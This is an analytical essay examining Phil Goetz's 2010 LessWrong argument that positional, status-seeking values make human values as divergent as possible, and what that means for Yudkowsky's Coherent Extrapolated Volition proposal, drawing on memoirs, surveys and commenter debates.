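# "Human Values Differ as Much as Values Can Differ": Phil Goetz's Argument and Coherent Extrapolated Volition

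## What coherent extrapolated volition asks of human values

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal for what goal to give an artificial intelligence so capable that nobody could overrule it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at the Singularity Institute in California (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), published it in 2004. The AI would act on what humans would want in common if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Six years later Phil Goetz, a frequent contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, argued that human values already differ from one another about as much as any values could. If he is right, it is harder to find what people would want in common, and how much harder depends on what exactly CEV requires them to share.

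### Friendly AI and the choice of a goal

"Friendly AI" is Yudkowsky's name for a very powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. His earlier work *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, and tried to describe the design that would make an AI benevolent. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) split the subject into three problems. The first, a technical one, is to make an AI that rewrites its own code keep the same goal through every rewrite. The second, which he thought was the hard part, is to find a kind of goal that does not automatically end with the extinction of the human species. The third is "choosing something nice to do with the AI", and CEV is his answer to that problem alone. He was rather impatient with this third problem, writing that arguing about Friendliness is "easy, fun, and distracting" and comparing it to planning the victory party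 before winning the revolution.

The choice still matters, because a powerful AI with a slightly wrong goal could do enormous damage. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, builders train an AI to make humans smile, and it goes on to cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. This can happen without any malfunction, because the AI's goal became smiles themselves rather than the happiness its builders took them to indicate.

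Philosophers call something a terminal value if a person wants it for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most people want money as a means. Happiness and the company of one's children are more plausible terminal values. Goetz often calls terminal values "top-level goals."

Yudkowsky thinks it hopeless to write down humanity's terminal values and hand the list to the AI, partly because the list is so long. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the proposal, cites the moral philosopher William Frankena, whose catalogue of things good in themselves begins with life, consciousness and activity, runs to dozens of items and is surely still incomplete. The list might also be wrong. On one view discussed in the Arbital article, ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence would have told it to aim at glorious deaths in battle,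 and we have no guarantee of doing better. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky (2008) insisted that programmers must not write in their own favourite ideals, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. They should have the AI work out what the values of the whole species would become on reflection, and act on the result.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky was answering in that piece, did not accept that this made the programmers neutral. Hanson replied that a preference for a process that considers everybody's wants is still somebody's preference, and that many people will see the attempt to impose it on the world as an act of war against them. Yudkowsky answered that two people can both be doing what they like and still differ morally, as when one offers to divide a pie evenly and the other grabs all of it. This seems fair as a point about motives, but it is far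 from obvious that everything people want can be divided like a pie.

### A decision and a volition

Yudkowsky introduces the word "volition" with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B. Someone who knew where the diamond was and gave him box A anyway would be doing what he asked without helping him.

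Yudkowsky offers several explanations, not quite equivalent, of why giving Fred box A would not give him what he wants. Fred will be disappointed with box A and would have been happier with box B. He will later wish he had chosen differently. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and named box A only because he guessed the diamond was there. Had he known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B. CEV builds chiefly on this last explanation. It defines a person's volition by what the person would choose under better conditions, and Yudkowsky calls working out that choice "extrapolation".

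In the box example, the extrapolation is so short that hardly anyone would notice it. So Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want the code of a Friendly AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. By then he may hold beliefs that he would hardly recognise today. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". If the distance is short, a person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once somebody explained it, but if it is long, the person would find the wish incomprehensible.

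The 2004 definition names four improvements in the people whose wishes the AI consults. They "knew more", which covers the diamond example. They "thought faster", which covers a person who has all the facts but has not had time to use them. Yudkowsky's example is someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana, who would see and prefer a much simpler one after another week's thought. He stretches "thought faster" to include thinking better.

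The next condition, that people "were more the people we wished we were", is harder. Suppose Fred has decided to kill a man named Steve, and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind finds that he made up this reason and simply hates Steve. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. If he hated Steve less, he would be horrified at what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

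Few readers will object to that verdict, but reaching it means discounting one of Fred's desires on the basis of another, rather than correcting his beliefs. In the diamond case Fred wanted the same thing throughout, whereas here he wants two incompatible things and the extrapolation favors the one he approves of. Arbital briefly acknowledges the difficulty, noting that allowing for greater self-control raises the question of which parts of a self should control the others. Someone who longs to be more admired than everybody else might, on reflection, disown that longing as Fred disowns his hatred, but might equally well stand by it.

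Last, the AI should extrapolate what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include how people change one another, including the social forces that make them nicer, rather than predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell. He also wanted the AI to ask which of Fred's desires Fred would want it to count before asking what those desires imply.

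Coherent extrapolated volition would let an AI set aside a person's stated disagreement, which Yudkowsky would not let a human being do. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky writes, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating what others would want and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good.

### Whether a person's values settle, and whether people's values agree

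CEV can run into two difficulties, which discussions of it often conflate. A person's values may never settle, however long that person reflects, or everyone's values may settle but conflict with one another.

Yudkowsky used rough terms for the problems with a single person's wants. "Spread" is unpredictability: perhaps nobody, not even the AI, can say whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow, only that the chance is 30 per cent. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain bitterly if he didn't. Arbital gives a more realistic example, in which a diner prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Each preference is clear, but together they form a circle, so the toppings can't be ranked from best to worst. Experiments in behavioural economics have found such circular preferences. One can still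 help such a person, for instance by offering all three toppings at once and seeing which they pick.

In the 2004 paper, "coherence" is a relation between people. Yudkowsky defined it as strong agreement among many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread on the matter in question, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Such agreement therefore needs people whose values have settled, but settled values do not guarantee agreement. Two rivals might each reflect for a thousand years and each conclude, with complete clarity, that he wants to be the only champion, which they cannot both be.

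Goetz's argument has to succeed on this point, since people can want to rank above others without being confused. But CEV does not require all human values to agree, although its name suggests that humanity has a single coherent will. In a remark preserved in LessWrong's entry on CEV, Yudkowsky explained that "coherent" means that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts" of an extrapolated volition, not that the volition is bound to cohere. If nearly everyone, after reflection, would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

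CEV requires enough agreement, on important enough matters, for the AI to have something worth doing. This is a much weaker requirement than agreement about everything, or even about most things, but people might still fail to meet it. The two main problems with CEV, according to the same LessWrong entry, are that human values may not converge and that CEV would be very difficult to build. Yudkowsky thinks human minds are on the whole very much alike, but he grants in the Arbital restatement that people probably do not all have the same moral questions in their heads.

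### How much of the 2004 proposal survived

Critics sometimes use the odd publication history of Yudkowsky's paper to dismiss the whole idea. He wrote that his information was current as of May 2004 and should not become badly obsolete until late June, when he planned "to have an unexpected insight". According to a note added later, it took two days. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a later essay proposing an alternative to CEV, repeats that Yudkowsky considered the idea obsolete almost immediately. One reader of his 2008 list of positions was plainly exasperated that the goal of the whole project still rested on a document its author had labelled out of date.

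But according to the note, the text "isn't too far from the mark", and his later writing supports this. In 2008 he was still referring readers to the paper for the full treatment. The Arbital version keeps extrapolation in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better self-knowledge with some added self-control. It also keeps the rule of acting only where most people, extrapolated this way, would predictably want the same thing. Its short definition no longer mentions growing up farther together, which is a loss for anyone who hoped that living and arguing together would bring people's values closer.

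The larger change concerns when to use CEV. Yudkowsky now thinks it is far too difficult a target for anyone's first attempt at a very powerful AI. He thinks the first such system should carry out limited tasks, and that the people in a project might agree in advance to try CEV with their second. The evolutionary-psychology essay concedes that no replacement for CEV has won wide acceptance. CEV therefore remains a live proposal, and Goetz's 2010 objection is still relevant.

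### Goetz's post of May 2010

Goetz published that objection in the first days of May 2010, no later than the 4th. LessWrong's *2010 Articles*, a chronological index of the site, lists "Human values differ as much as values can differ" between the quotations thread for May and Alicorn's *But Somebody Would Have Noticed* (2010), which is dated 4 May.

He had been writing about values for some weeks. In the post just before this one, Goetz (2010), in *Averaging value systems is worse than choosing one*, treated a value system as a network of nodes joined by weighted connections, and gave a formula for how far the system is at odds with itself:

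IC = −Σ wᵢⱼ vᵢ vⱼ

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the values of two nodes, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection between them, and the sum runs over all pairs. Two strongly positive nodes lower the internal conflict (IC) if the connection between them is positive and raise it if the connection is negative. Goetz preferred systems with little conflict. He also remarked in passing that moral nihilism, the view that no value system is better than any other, was in his opinion "central to CEV". This reading is doubtful, because CEV's author thought some outcomes were worse than others, such as a universe filled with smiley faces. But the remark does show that Goetz knew of CEV and had views about it before he wrote the May post.

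Goetz first titled the post "Male and Female Friendly AI" because he drew his evidence from two Hollywood memoirs in which, as he read them, the men and the women wanted different kinds of things. Several readers told him that the labels were a distraction. He changed the title partly for that reason and partly because he thought readers were stopping at the familiar point that one cannot please everybody, and missing his claim that most of the variation among possible values already exists among humans. He warned that the change would break existing links, but another reader pointed out that the site ignores the title words in a link's address, so old links containing the first title would still work.

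Goetz argues that some people want things for what they are, while others want to rank above other people. No AI, however powerful, can rank everybody above everybody else. Human values therefore already differ in the way that matters most to anyone trying to satisfy them all, so reconciling them may be hardly easier than reconciling the values of every possible mind.

In the post, Goetz writes about Friendly AI and never mentions CEV. He thought a Friendly AI should give people what they value without changing their values, and that an AI that "corrected" people's top-level goals would be unfriendly by definition. His commenters brought up CEV. One objected that a Friendly AI would preserve the goals people would have if they were wiser and better, which might differ from their current goals. Another thought Goetz had a good point, but added that status-seekers, once extrapolated, would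 see it too and would have to settle for some compromise. Goetz suggested in the comments that CEV might be Friendly AI without the belief in terminal values, but retracted this after rereading what Yudkowsky had written about terminal values.

Goetz's argument would need two further premises to show that humanity has no coherent extrapolated volition. Some readers have drawn that conclusion from the post, but Goetz did not write it. The first premise is that the wish to outrank other people survives the sort of reflection that rid Fred of his hatred for Steve. Goetz held that an AI should not remove such a wish, which is different from claiming that the people who have it would keep it. The second is that people who can never agree about rank would agree about nothing else important, and the post gives no argument for this.

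## Wanting things and wanting rank

Goetz bases his argument on two Hollywood memoirs, *Don't Mind If I Do*, by the actor George Hamilton, and *The Kid Stays in the Picture*, by the producer Robert Evans. As he reads them, the men mostly treat status as a way of getting women, and once they have succeeded they are often happy to retire to a yacht or a mansion. The women want the status itself. They want every head in a famous nightclub to turn when they walk in, and they want to arrive at a hotel at three in the morning and make the head chef get out of bed to cook them five courses.

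His most useful examples concern possessions. A man in these books may enjoy his antique cars in private, but a woman, Goetz writes, will not enjoy her Fabergé eggs unless she can show them to somebody, preferably somebody with slightly less impressive eggs. Yacht owners want theirs to be the longest, whatever length that takes.

### Whether film stars show what everyone wants

Goetz expected readers to object that film stars are not typical, but he argued that their behaviour shows what everybody would like to do, because the rich and famous can do as they please. Most people, he said, have too little money and too much regard for convention to pursue what they want, or even to admit to themselves what it is.

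His commenters rejected this, and they were right. One pointed out that Goetz had assumed, without evidence, that everyone else was like the few people whose wishes he could observe. People who become celebrities probably craved attention more than most to begin with. Fame may also change what they want. A star may value seclusion only because photographers follow him everywhere, and an unknown man on a middling income would care much less about it. Goetz wondered whether a culture picks celebrities who fit its stereotypes. Two men wrote these memoirs, so what we learn from them about women's motives is second-hand.

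However, Goetz did not need film stars to be typical. He said that he had done no study or survey, that no real person has values purely of one kind, and that he was not trying to make a point about men or women. He said he could equally have written about sport, where some people play to win and others for fun. A few clear cases are enough to show that a want exists, and Hollywood has plenty. We can't learn from the memoirs how common or strong the want is, which matters a good deal if an AI is to act only on what nearly everyone would want.

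### Properties and positions

Goetz eventually adopted his commenters' terms, "non-positional" and "positional" values. A non-positional value depends on a thing's own properties, as when someone likes a yacht because it is fast and comfortable. A positional value depends on a thing's rank among others of its kind, so the same yacht becomes worth less to its owner when a neighbour buys a longer one.

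The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the phrase "positional good" in 1976. According to the philosopher Drissen in *A Losing Game*, Hirsch used it for things in fixed supply, such as Rembrandts and beachfront land, which go to whoever has the highest income relative to other people. Philosophers later began to use it for goods whose worth to their owner depends on how much of them other people have, which is close to Goetz's meaning.

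The older meaning exposes a gap in his scheme. Goetz treats "non-positional" as another way of saying "mutually satisfiable", meaning that everyone who holds a value could in principle fulfil it at once. But two collectors may love the same Rembrandt purely for its brushwork, and they can't both own it even though neither cares about rank. The Hollywood men present a similar problem. Each wants a large number of beautiful women, and there are not enough for every man to have a large number, even if we ignore what the women want. Goetz half concedes this when he says that handing out Rolls-Royces would not get the men any more women, and he claims only that their desires are "in theory" mutually satisfiable. Food, health and comfortable houses would have been better examples of things everyone could have at once.

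The total amount of rank in a group is fixed, so its members cannot all gain rank at once. Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara care about who is richest, and we give 2 points to whoever comes first, 1 to whoever comes second and 0 to whoever comes last. The total is 3 in any order. It is still 3 if all three become ten times richer, or if they become exactly equal and get 1 point each. For n people the total is n(n − 1)/2, regardless of their wealth. A good harvest, by contrast, can give all three of them more bread.

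Goetz calls status "a zero-sum value", meaning that one person's gain always equals what others lose. This is true of the points, but people may value the points differently. Anna may long to be first, while Boris hardly minds coming second. Drissen notes that when one person gains 5 from moving up, the person who moves down may lose 1 or 10, so she prefers to call such contests "win-lose". The correction doesn't weaken Goetz's argument, because as long as each of the three prefers a higher place to a lower one, any change that moves Anna up moves somebody else down, and no ordering gives all of them what they most want.

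Goetz gives the tie too little attention. If Anna wants to be above the others, a three-way tie disappoints her. If she only wants nobody to be above her, the tie satisfies her, and Boris and Clara can have the same wish fulfilled at the same time. The two wishes are easy to confuse because both make people unhappy when a neighbour gets richer, but only the wish to be above others supports Goetz's conclusion.

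### What people choose in surveys

In *Is more always better?* (1998), the economists Solnick and Hemenway asked ordinary people to choose between two imaginary worlds, to see how much they cared about rank. In the first, they would have more than everyone else. In the second, they would have twice as much as in the first, but less than everyone else. When the question was about income, 48 per cent chose to be poorer but ahead, according to Harvard Magazine.

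Most surveys of this kind have used students or other people who were easy to reach. For *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) surveyed 1,552 people in Germany, aged 18 to 75, online in December 2022. Respondents could choose between two worlds with the same prices, or state no preference. In World A, the respondent earns 3,000 euros a month after tax and others earn 2,000. In World B, the respondent earns 4,000 and others earn 6,000. World A was the choice of 32.8 per cent. Fewer people chose the better rank for leisure (25.3 per cent) and debt (16.4 per cent). A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the better rank than the better absolute figure.

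A much smaller share of Germans than Americans chose rank over income, although doing so cost the Germans only a quarter of their possible income, compared with half in the earlier survey. The samples were different, and some people who would otherwise have chosen World A may have said they had no preference, so it would be unwise to make much of the gap. In both surveys, a large minority say they would accept less money to be ahead.

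Behringer and colleagues also tested whether these answers were related to how much people compare themselves with others. They asked people to rate, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with three statements, such as that they often compare their social recognition and popularity with other people's. Those who compared themselves more were more likely to choose the higher rank for every item except debt. The result for income held after the researchers controlled for people's satisfaction with their income and leisure, their belief in hard work, and their views on growth and the environment.

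This is much better evidence than two memoirs, but it falls short of what Goetz needs in two ways. First, a parent may want a clever child to be ahead of other children because universities and employers have few places to offer, which makes rank a means to something else. Second, somebody who chooses World A may simply dislike being poorer than others. The survey didn't include a world in which everybody earns 4,000 euros, so we can't tell how many people want to be above others rather than just not below them. A story that Hemenway told Harvard Magazine illustrates the problem. His five-year-old son came home from a party with three small presents, while the boy whose party it was had received five. When asked whether the party had been fun, his son replied that it hadn't been fair. He might have been satisfied with the same number of presents as the other boy.

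Some economists distrust the method. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers structure the survey and how much respondents know, and that people pursue real income in their actual choices. But *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (2026), which covers 109 nations, found that a person's income rank had about twice the coefficient of a college degree in predicting how well people thought their lives were going. This does not show that people want rank for its own sake, but it would be odd if they didn't care about it at all.

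*Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes a 2005 study by Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman that found women care more than men about relative income and consumption. This slightly supports Goetz's impression of Hollywood, though his argument doesn't depend on it.

### A hard task and an impossible one

Goetz next imagines two Friendly AIs. The first assumes that people want things for their properties and tries to give everyone the things they want, which Goetz calls a tough task. The second assumes that people want others to consider them better than everybody else, or at least everybody else of their own sex, and tries to give them that. This is impossible because people can't all come first.

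Goetz suggests a few desperate measures for the second AI. It might send people on journeys at close to the speed of light, timed so that their periods of high status seem longer than their periods of low status. It might use drugs to heighten the pleasure of being on top and dull the pain of being at the bottom. If its only goal were to maximize average happiness, its best plan would probably be to painlessly kill everyone except one man and one woman, who would then each be the best of their sex. Goetz is joking, but he wants to show how different the two AIs would make the world, although both serve values found in "the same species at the same time in the same place".

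One commenter objected that neither machine is a Friendly AI, because a Friendly AI would act on the whole of human morality rather than one isolated wish. Goetz answered that if a single value already causes trouble, he did not see how adding many others would make things easier. But more values could help, because they give people something to trade. Someone who wants both rank and good food may accept a lower rank in return for better dinners. The imaginary AIs still show that no amount of power or intelligence will put everyone on top, which is all Goetz needs them to show.

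### Ways round the ranking

Several commenters thought that a clever enough AI could get around the fixed total, and their most popular suggestion was to have many rankings instead of one. Fred could be a great pianist, Jim a great computer engineer and Sheila a great chef. Someone who owns second-rate Fabergé eggs could decide that roses matter more, and pity the people who wasted their money on eggs. In the earlier example, if there are three contests and Anna, Boris and Clara each care about a different one, each can score 2 in the contest they care about, for a total of 6 rather than 3. The economist David Friedman has made a similar point, drawing on his student days at Harvard. He says that status is relative, but that my status can be higher than yours without yours being lower than mine.

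Another commenter was unconvinced and recalled a dispute from 2006. The writer Will Wilkinson had claimed that free-market societies reduce conflict by providing so many hierarchies that everybody can be near the top of one. Contributors to the blog Crooked Timber replied that all these hierarchies belong to a single larger one. The commenter agreed, saying that the best player of the online game World of Warcraft still ranks below the hundredth-best tennis player and would immediately trade places if he could.

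His opponents replied that the larger hierarchy need not look the same to everyone in it. The tennis player would rather be first at tennis and second at the game, the gamer would rather have it the other way round, and both can be satisfied. One of them added that people evolved to care about their standing among those they actually meet, so a gamer may hardly notice tennis players. The sceptic answered that a brain which evolved for small tribes needs to see people's faces, and that shutting out the rest of society is a milder form of solitary confinement. At this point the argument turned to whether people play World of Warcraft in the same room as their friends. (Some do.)

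The participants in this exchange relied mostly on anecdotes, but evidence could settle their disagreement. If most people who want status want to excel at something in front of people they respect, an AI could help them a great deal. It could not do the same for someone who wants to be the center of attention in every group.

A different suggestion was to add people at the bottom. An AI could give every human a volcano lair and two dozen artificial servants with minds of their own. One humanoid in twenty-five would then be human, so every human would be in the top 4 per cent. Goetz dismissed this as equivalent to fooling people, or to shutting them in a simulated world like the one in the film *The Matrix*. That would be fair if the servants had no minds, but servants with minds really would rank below each human, so nobody would be fooled. If the AI also made servants who didn't mind their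 position, nobody would be unhappy with it either. We may find breeding contented servants repulsive, and humans would still compete with one another for the highest places. But Goetz's arithmetic does not rule it out, because he assumed a fixed group of people who all want to be on top.

One reader agreed that an AI should not convert people to other values, but he trusted people to persuade one another to enjoy positive-sum games, in which everyone can gain, and said he did this all the time. Goetz's principle allows this, since it forbids an AI, not other people, to "correct" people's top-level goals. But the principle is harder to apply than it looks. Another commenter observed that an AI could change people's values without rewiring anyone's brain, by buying an entertainment company and putting the values it preferred into a soap opera. Goetz himself says that a person who first wants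 status as a means often comes to want it for its own sake, because status and the things it brings have gone together for so long. If ordinary life changes people's top-level goals all the time, an AI that must leave them alone needs a way to decide which changes count as interference, a problem Goetz raises but does not solve.

### Giving people the feeling of status

The remaining solution is to give people the feeling of high rank. One commenter called this a fairly easy fix, arguing that people value a sense of respectability, importance and pride, which many have without outranking anyone. He thought most people who enjoy ordering others about are trying to avoid a pain that will never come, such as being unloved because they are unimportant. Correcting this false belief would not change what they value. Goetz replied that these were not the people he was talking about, and that the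 commenter was merely calling other people's values unhealthy. The first reply is fair, but the second misses the point. A third commenter noted that people's actions are not always good evidence of their values, because they may be wrong about what those actions will bring them.

Goetz had a more ambitious argument for rejecting this escape. He said that if a computer program can be conscious, then consciousness comes from computation, and all that matters about people's values is their computational structure. The structure of status requires some people to rank low so that others can rank high. Suppose an AI identifies the feeling people get when others look up to them and produces it in everyone, with nobody at the bottom. The feeling now has a different cause and will lead to different behaviour, so it is part of a different computation. The person therefore has a different experience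 and a different value, and the AI has discarded the old value instead of satisfying it.

Goetz can think of only three ways to interpret what such an AI would have done, and he finds all of them unacceptable. The first is that consciousness does not depend on computational structure, which he thinks leads to vitalism, the belief that living things contain a special non-physical force. The second is that the AI has changed people's experience and values, as he has just argued. The third is that it has put each person in a private simulated world, where they carry out computations with the same structure as before.

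The argument has a gap near the beginning. If consciousness comes from computation, then two brains that compute exactly the same thing must have the same experience, but it doesn't follow that two brains that compute different things must have different experiences. Two programs can sort a list of names by different methods and produce the same list, and Goetz gives no reason why different computations couldn't likewise produce the same experience.

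Not every change in a computation changes a value, either. Learning a telephone number alters what a brain computes but doesn't destroy the person's values. Goetz could reply that he means only changes to the part of the computation that makes up the value. But he would then need to say which part that is, and he doubts that human minds have a clearly marked set of top-level goals. The charge of vitalism is also unfair, since someone can believe that consciousness depends on brain chemistry without believing in anything non-physical.

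The simulated world is the hardest case for Goetz because, by his own account, it leaves the person's computations unchanged. If only computation mattered, he would have no reason to object to it. His real objection must be that a status-seeker wants to outrank actual people and does not do so in the simulation. That is a good objection, and it needs no theory of consciousness. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wanted a diamond, and he would not have got it if an AI had given him an empty box and the sensation of owning one. Similarly, a woman who wants to be more admired than anyone else in Hollywood does not get her wish from a pleasant feeling or simulated admirers. But if she only wanted to feel important, she has no reason to refuse the feeling, and an AI could give it to everyone else too.

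## How different human values are, and whether reflection would change that

The title of Goetz's post doesn't follow even if he is right that some people want to outrank others and would accept no substitute. People have always wanted things they can't all have, and hardly anyone concludes from this that human values differ as much as values can. Goetz reaches that conclusion through an analogy from mathematics.

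### Two series and some gas clouds

In the geometric series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which Goetz associates with the Greek philosopher Zeno, each term is half the one before, and the total approaches 1 without ever reaching it. The harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, looks similar, but its total grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four, the next eight, and so on. Goetz calls the two series "as different as series can be" because one converges and the other does not.

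Goetz thinks values divide sharply into those that are mutually satisfiable and those that are not, and that this division matters most to a Friendly AI. He grants that humans have covered only a tiny portion of the space of possible values, but they already have values of both kinds. He imagines gas clouds in Antares, a distant star, that have values too. If the clouds could all fulfil one of these values together, Goetz says, then for a Friendly AI's purposes that value is more similar to a human love of antique cars than either is to a human wish for status.

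Goetz's test is flawed because which series are most alike depends on what we want to know about them. The series 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + … also grows without limit, so by his test the harmonic series resembles it more than it resembles Zeno's. But after twenty terms the harmonic series has reached about 3.6, which is much closer to Zeno's series, at almost 1, than to the doubling series, at more than a million.

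The same goes for the gas clouds. If each of them wants the whole galaxy to consist of warm hydrogen, they can all have this at once, so their value is mutually satisfiable, even though they would have to destroy us to get it. Similarly, a million paperclip maximizers, imaginary AIs that care only about how many paperclips exist, could all be satisfied by the same universe full of paperclips. By Goetz's test, the paperclip maximizer has more in common with the car lover than the car lover has with a film star who wants the best table. But for an AI trying to look after human beings, the paperclip maximizer would be a catastrophe, whereas the film star would only be a nuisance. Goetz's test measures whether everyone who shares a value can be satisfied, but not whether anyone else could live alongside them.

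On one way of counting, Goetz is nearly right that most of the variation among possible values already exists among humans. If each person scores 1 for holding a positional value and 0 for not holding it, and a share p of people score 1, the variance is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If a third of people hold the value, the variance is 0.22, close to the maximum. But suppose we add a hundred other yes-or-no questions, such as whether to turn everyone into hydrogen, on which all humans agree and other possible minds might not. If we count every question equally, humans now show less than 1 per cent of the possible variance.

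The obvious reply to Goetz, that human ideals form a tight cluster among all the ideals a mind could have, is correct if we count this way. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's posts had already objected to this kind of reply, saying that what all humans have in common is irrelevant to their arguments with one another, and that people still vary enormously from a human point of view. That objection is reasonable if we want to settle a quarrel, but less so if we are choosing a goal for an AI that should act only where people agree. Such a goal has to cover the things nobody bothers to argue about, such as not becoming hydrogen.

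### Difference and conflict

Even very different values need not conflict. On Goetz's account, a man who loves his antique cars for their own sake and a woman who wants every head in the nightclub to turn hold values as different as values can be. An AI could satisfy both of them, since he would rather be in his garage than at the nightclub. But it couldn't satisfy two women who each wanted every head in the same nightclub to turn toward her, even though their values would be nearly identical.

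Goetz therefore presents a good argument about conflict as an argument about difference. One commenter complained that "reconcile" was too vague to make his conclusion precise, and the nightclub example shows why. The two women already want the same thing, so their values are reconciled if that is all the word means. But if reconciling values means arranging the world so that everyone gets what they want, the two women are a harder case than any number of people with unusual hobbies.

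During an argument about whether a middle-class person today is better off than a king in 4000 BC, another commenter denied that status rules anybody's life. One participant guessed that 75 per cent of people would say they'd rather have been the king, but was at most 50 per cent confident that the true figure lay between 25 and 95 per cent. Someone else suggested that Kim Jong Il, who then ruled North Korea, preferred status to the wealth he could have had by opening up his country. But he wasn't giving up much comfort, since he had a collection of 20,000 films and had kidnapped a South Korean director to make more.

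The sceptical commenter accepted that people want status and denied only that it outweighs everything else. The commenter argued that people for whom it did would be "magical mutants", because evolution has given all humans roughly the same balance of basic motives. Goetz replied that he was less interested in how hard positional values are to satisfy than in developing a typology of values. He said that positional values were very different from the other kind, so reconciling all human values was not much easier than reconciling all possible ones. But a typology can't support that conclusion, because it only sorts values into kinds. How hard they are to reconcile depends on how many people hold each kind, how strongly they hold it, and what else they want.

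### Very nearly clones

The remark about mutants relies on an argument Yudkowsky made in June 2008 in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. Suppose a piece of brain wiring needs six genes working together, and each gene is present in a tenth of the population. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The genes almost never help anyone, so they don't spread. Evolution has to build complex machinery one gene at a time, and each gene must become nearly universal before another gene that depends on it gives much advantage. Yudkowsky concludes that everyone has the same basic emotional equipment, with only minor variations, and that we must all be "very nearly clones".

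Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had already argued this in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, while accepting that genetic variation makes every person biochemically unique. Yudkowsky's readers thought he had overstated it. One pointed out that a gene that does no harm on its own can spread even if only a fifth of the population has the gene it depends on, though it gets only a fifth of the benefit. Some variants do best when they are rare, so they neither die out nor take over, and another reader suspected that personality types work this way.

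Yudkowsky allowed one exception, for differences between the sexes, because natural selection can push men and women in different directions and neither sex can replace the other. Goetz had first sorted his Hollywood values into male and female, which happens to be the only large difference that Yudkowsky's theory allows. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that the principle doesn't cover ideas and customs, which people can change much faster than genes.

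Even if the theory is entirely correct, psychological unity gives us no reason to expect less conflict, though it is a good reason to doubt that human values differ as much as values can. Sexual jealousy is one of the human universals Yudkowsky mentions, and two men who are jealous over the same woman have the same emotional makeup but want incompatible things. If the wish for rank is also universal, then everyone wants high rank, which not everyone can have.

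In another 2008 post, Yudkowsky considers a moral disagreement between Bob, who thinks abortion is wrong, and Sally, who thinks it is right. He argues that Bob can be mistaken about what his own morality implies. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can feel, or he may still be influenced by a religious upbringing that he would now reject. Sally may be making mistakes too. If they would agree once both had corrected their errors, they disagree about a single question and at least one of them is wrong. By contrast, an AI that makes paperclips and another that makes pencils do different things without disagreeing about anything. Yudkowsky thought it extreme to say this of a fellow human being. He wrote that even a psychopath shares our moral frame of reference if he would choose, once fully informed, to take a pill that made him care about other people.

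Yudkowsky allowed that some psychopaths might refuse the pill. A commenter thought it far more extreme to suppose that not one of 6.5 billion people was a stable psychopath. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would also tell a gay person that they would take a pill to change their orientation if they were fully informed. The question is awkward because if we assume that reflection would make unusual people like the majority, we have assumed the agreement we were supposed to be looking for.

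The account also fits the desire for status badly. When Bob and Sally argue about abortion, one of them may be wrong, but two women who each want to be the most admired person in the room aren't making claims that evidence could correct. A commenter on Goetz's post wrote that a preference for good things to happen to oneself "can't be true or false".

### What people do and what they would want on reflection

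Matt Simpson, one of Goetz's commenters, objected to Goetz's use of the memoirs. He said we can't learn people's terminal values from what they do, because people discover those values only by thinking hard about them, and most people never have. He admitted that the rich may have more leisure for this, but said plenty of them still hadn't done it. Someone replied that people who believe they have worked out their own values are often the most confused, and that behaviour is the better guide. A third person noticed that the two meant different things by "what someone actually values", which can be either whatever moves that person most or what they would decide to act on after reflecting.

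Goetz used "values" to mean what moves people. He held that an organism's only real values are the ones it implements, and he referred Simpson to his recent post *Ethics is not geometry* (2010). In it, he describes psychology students who looked interested whenever their professor walked to the left of the room and bored whenever he walked to the right. By the end of the semester, the professor was giving his whole lecture from the front left corner, and when the students asked him why, he hadn't noticed he was doing it. Goetz thinks there is no right answer to whether the professor had a preference for that corner or a bias towards it.

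Goetz argues that our intuitions about such cases follow no consistent rule. We say that people who have sex with birth control are not making a mistake, even though sex evolved to produce children, because we judge by what they want rather than why the desire evolved. But by that rule, a fear of snakes would be a human value worth preserving even in a world where all the snakes were friendly machines. Goetz concludes that knowledge, habits of thought and surroundings together make up a value, and that changing any of them produces a different value. He says that extrapolating human values into a new environment therefore "gives an error message".

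If he is right, this is a problem for CEV, which changes what people know and how well they think. It also weakens Goetz's own argument, because he can no longer say that film stars value status for its own sake, only that they act as if they do in Hollywood, surrounded by photographers and headwaiters. And if every change in someone's surroundings replaces their values, then no AI could improve people's lives without breaking his rule against changing what they value. It seems more sensible to say that some changes preserve a value and others don't, and that we are often unsure which do.

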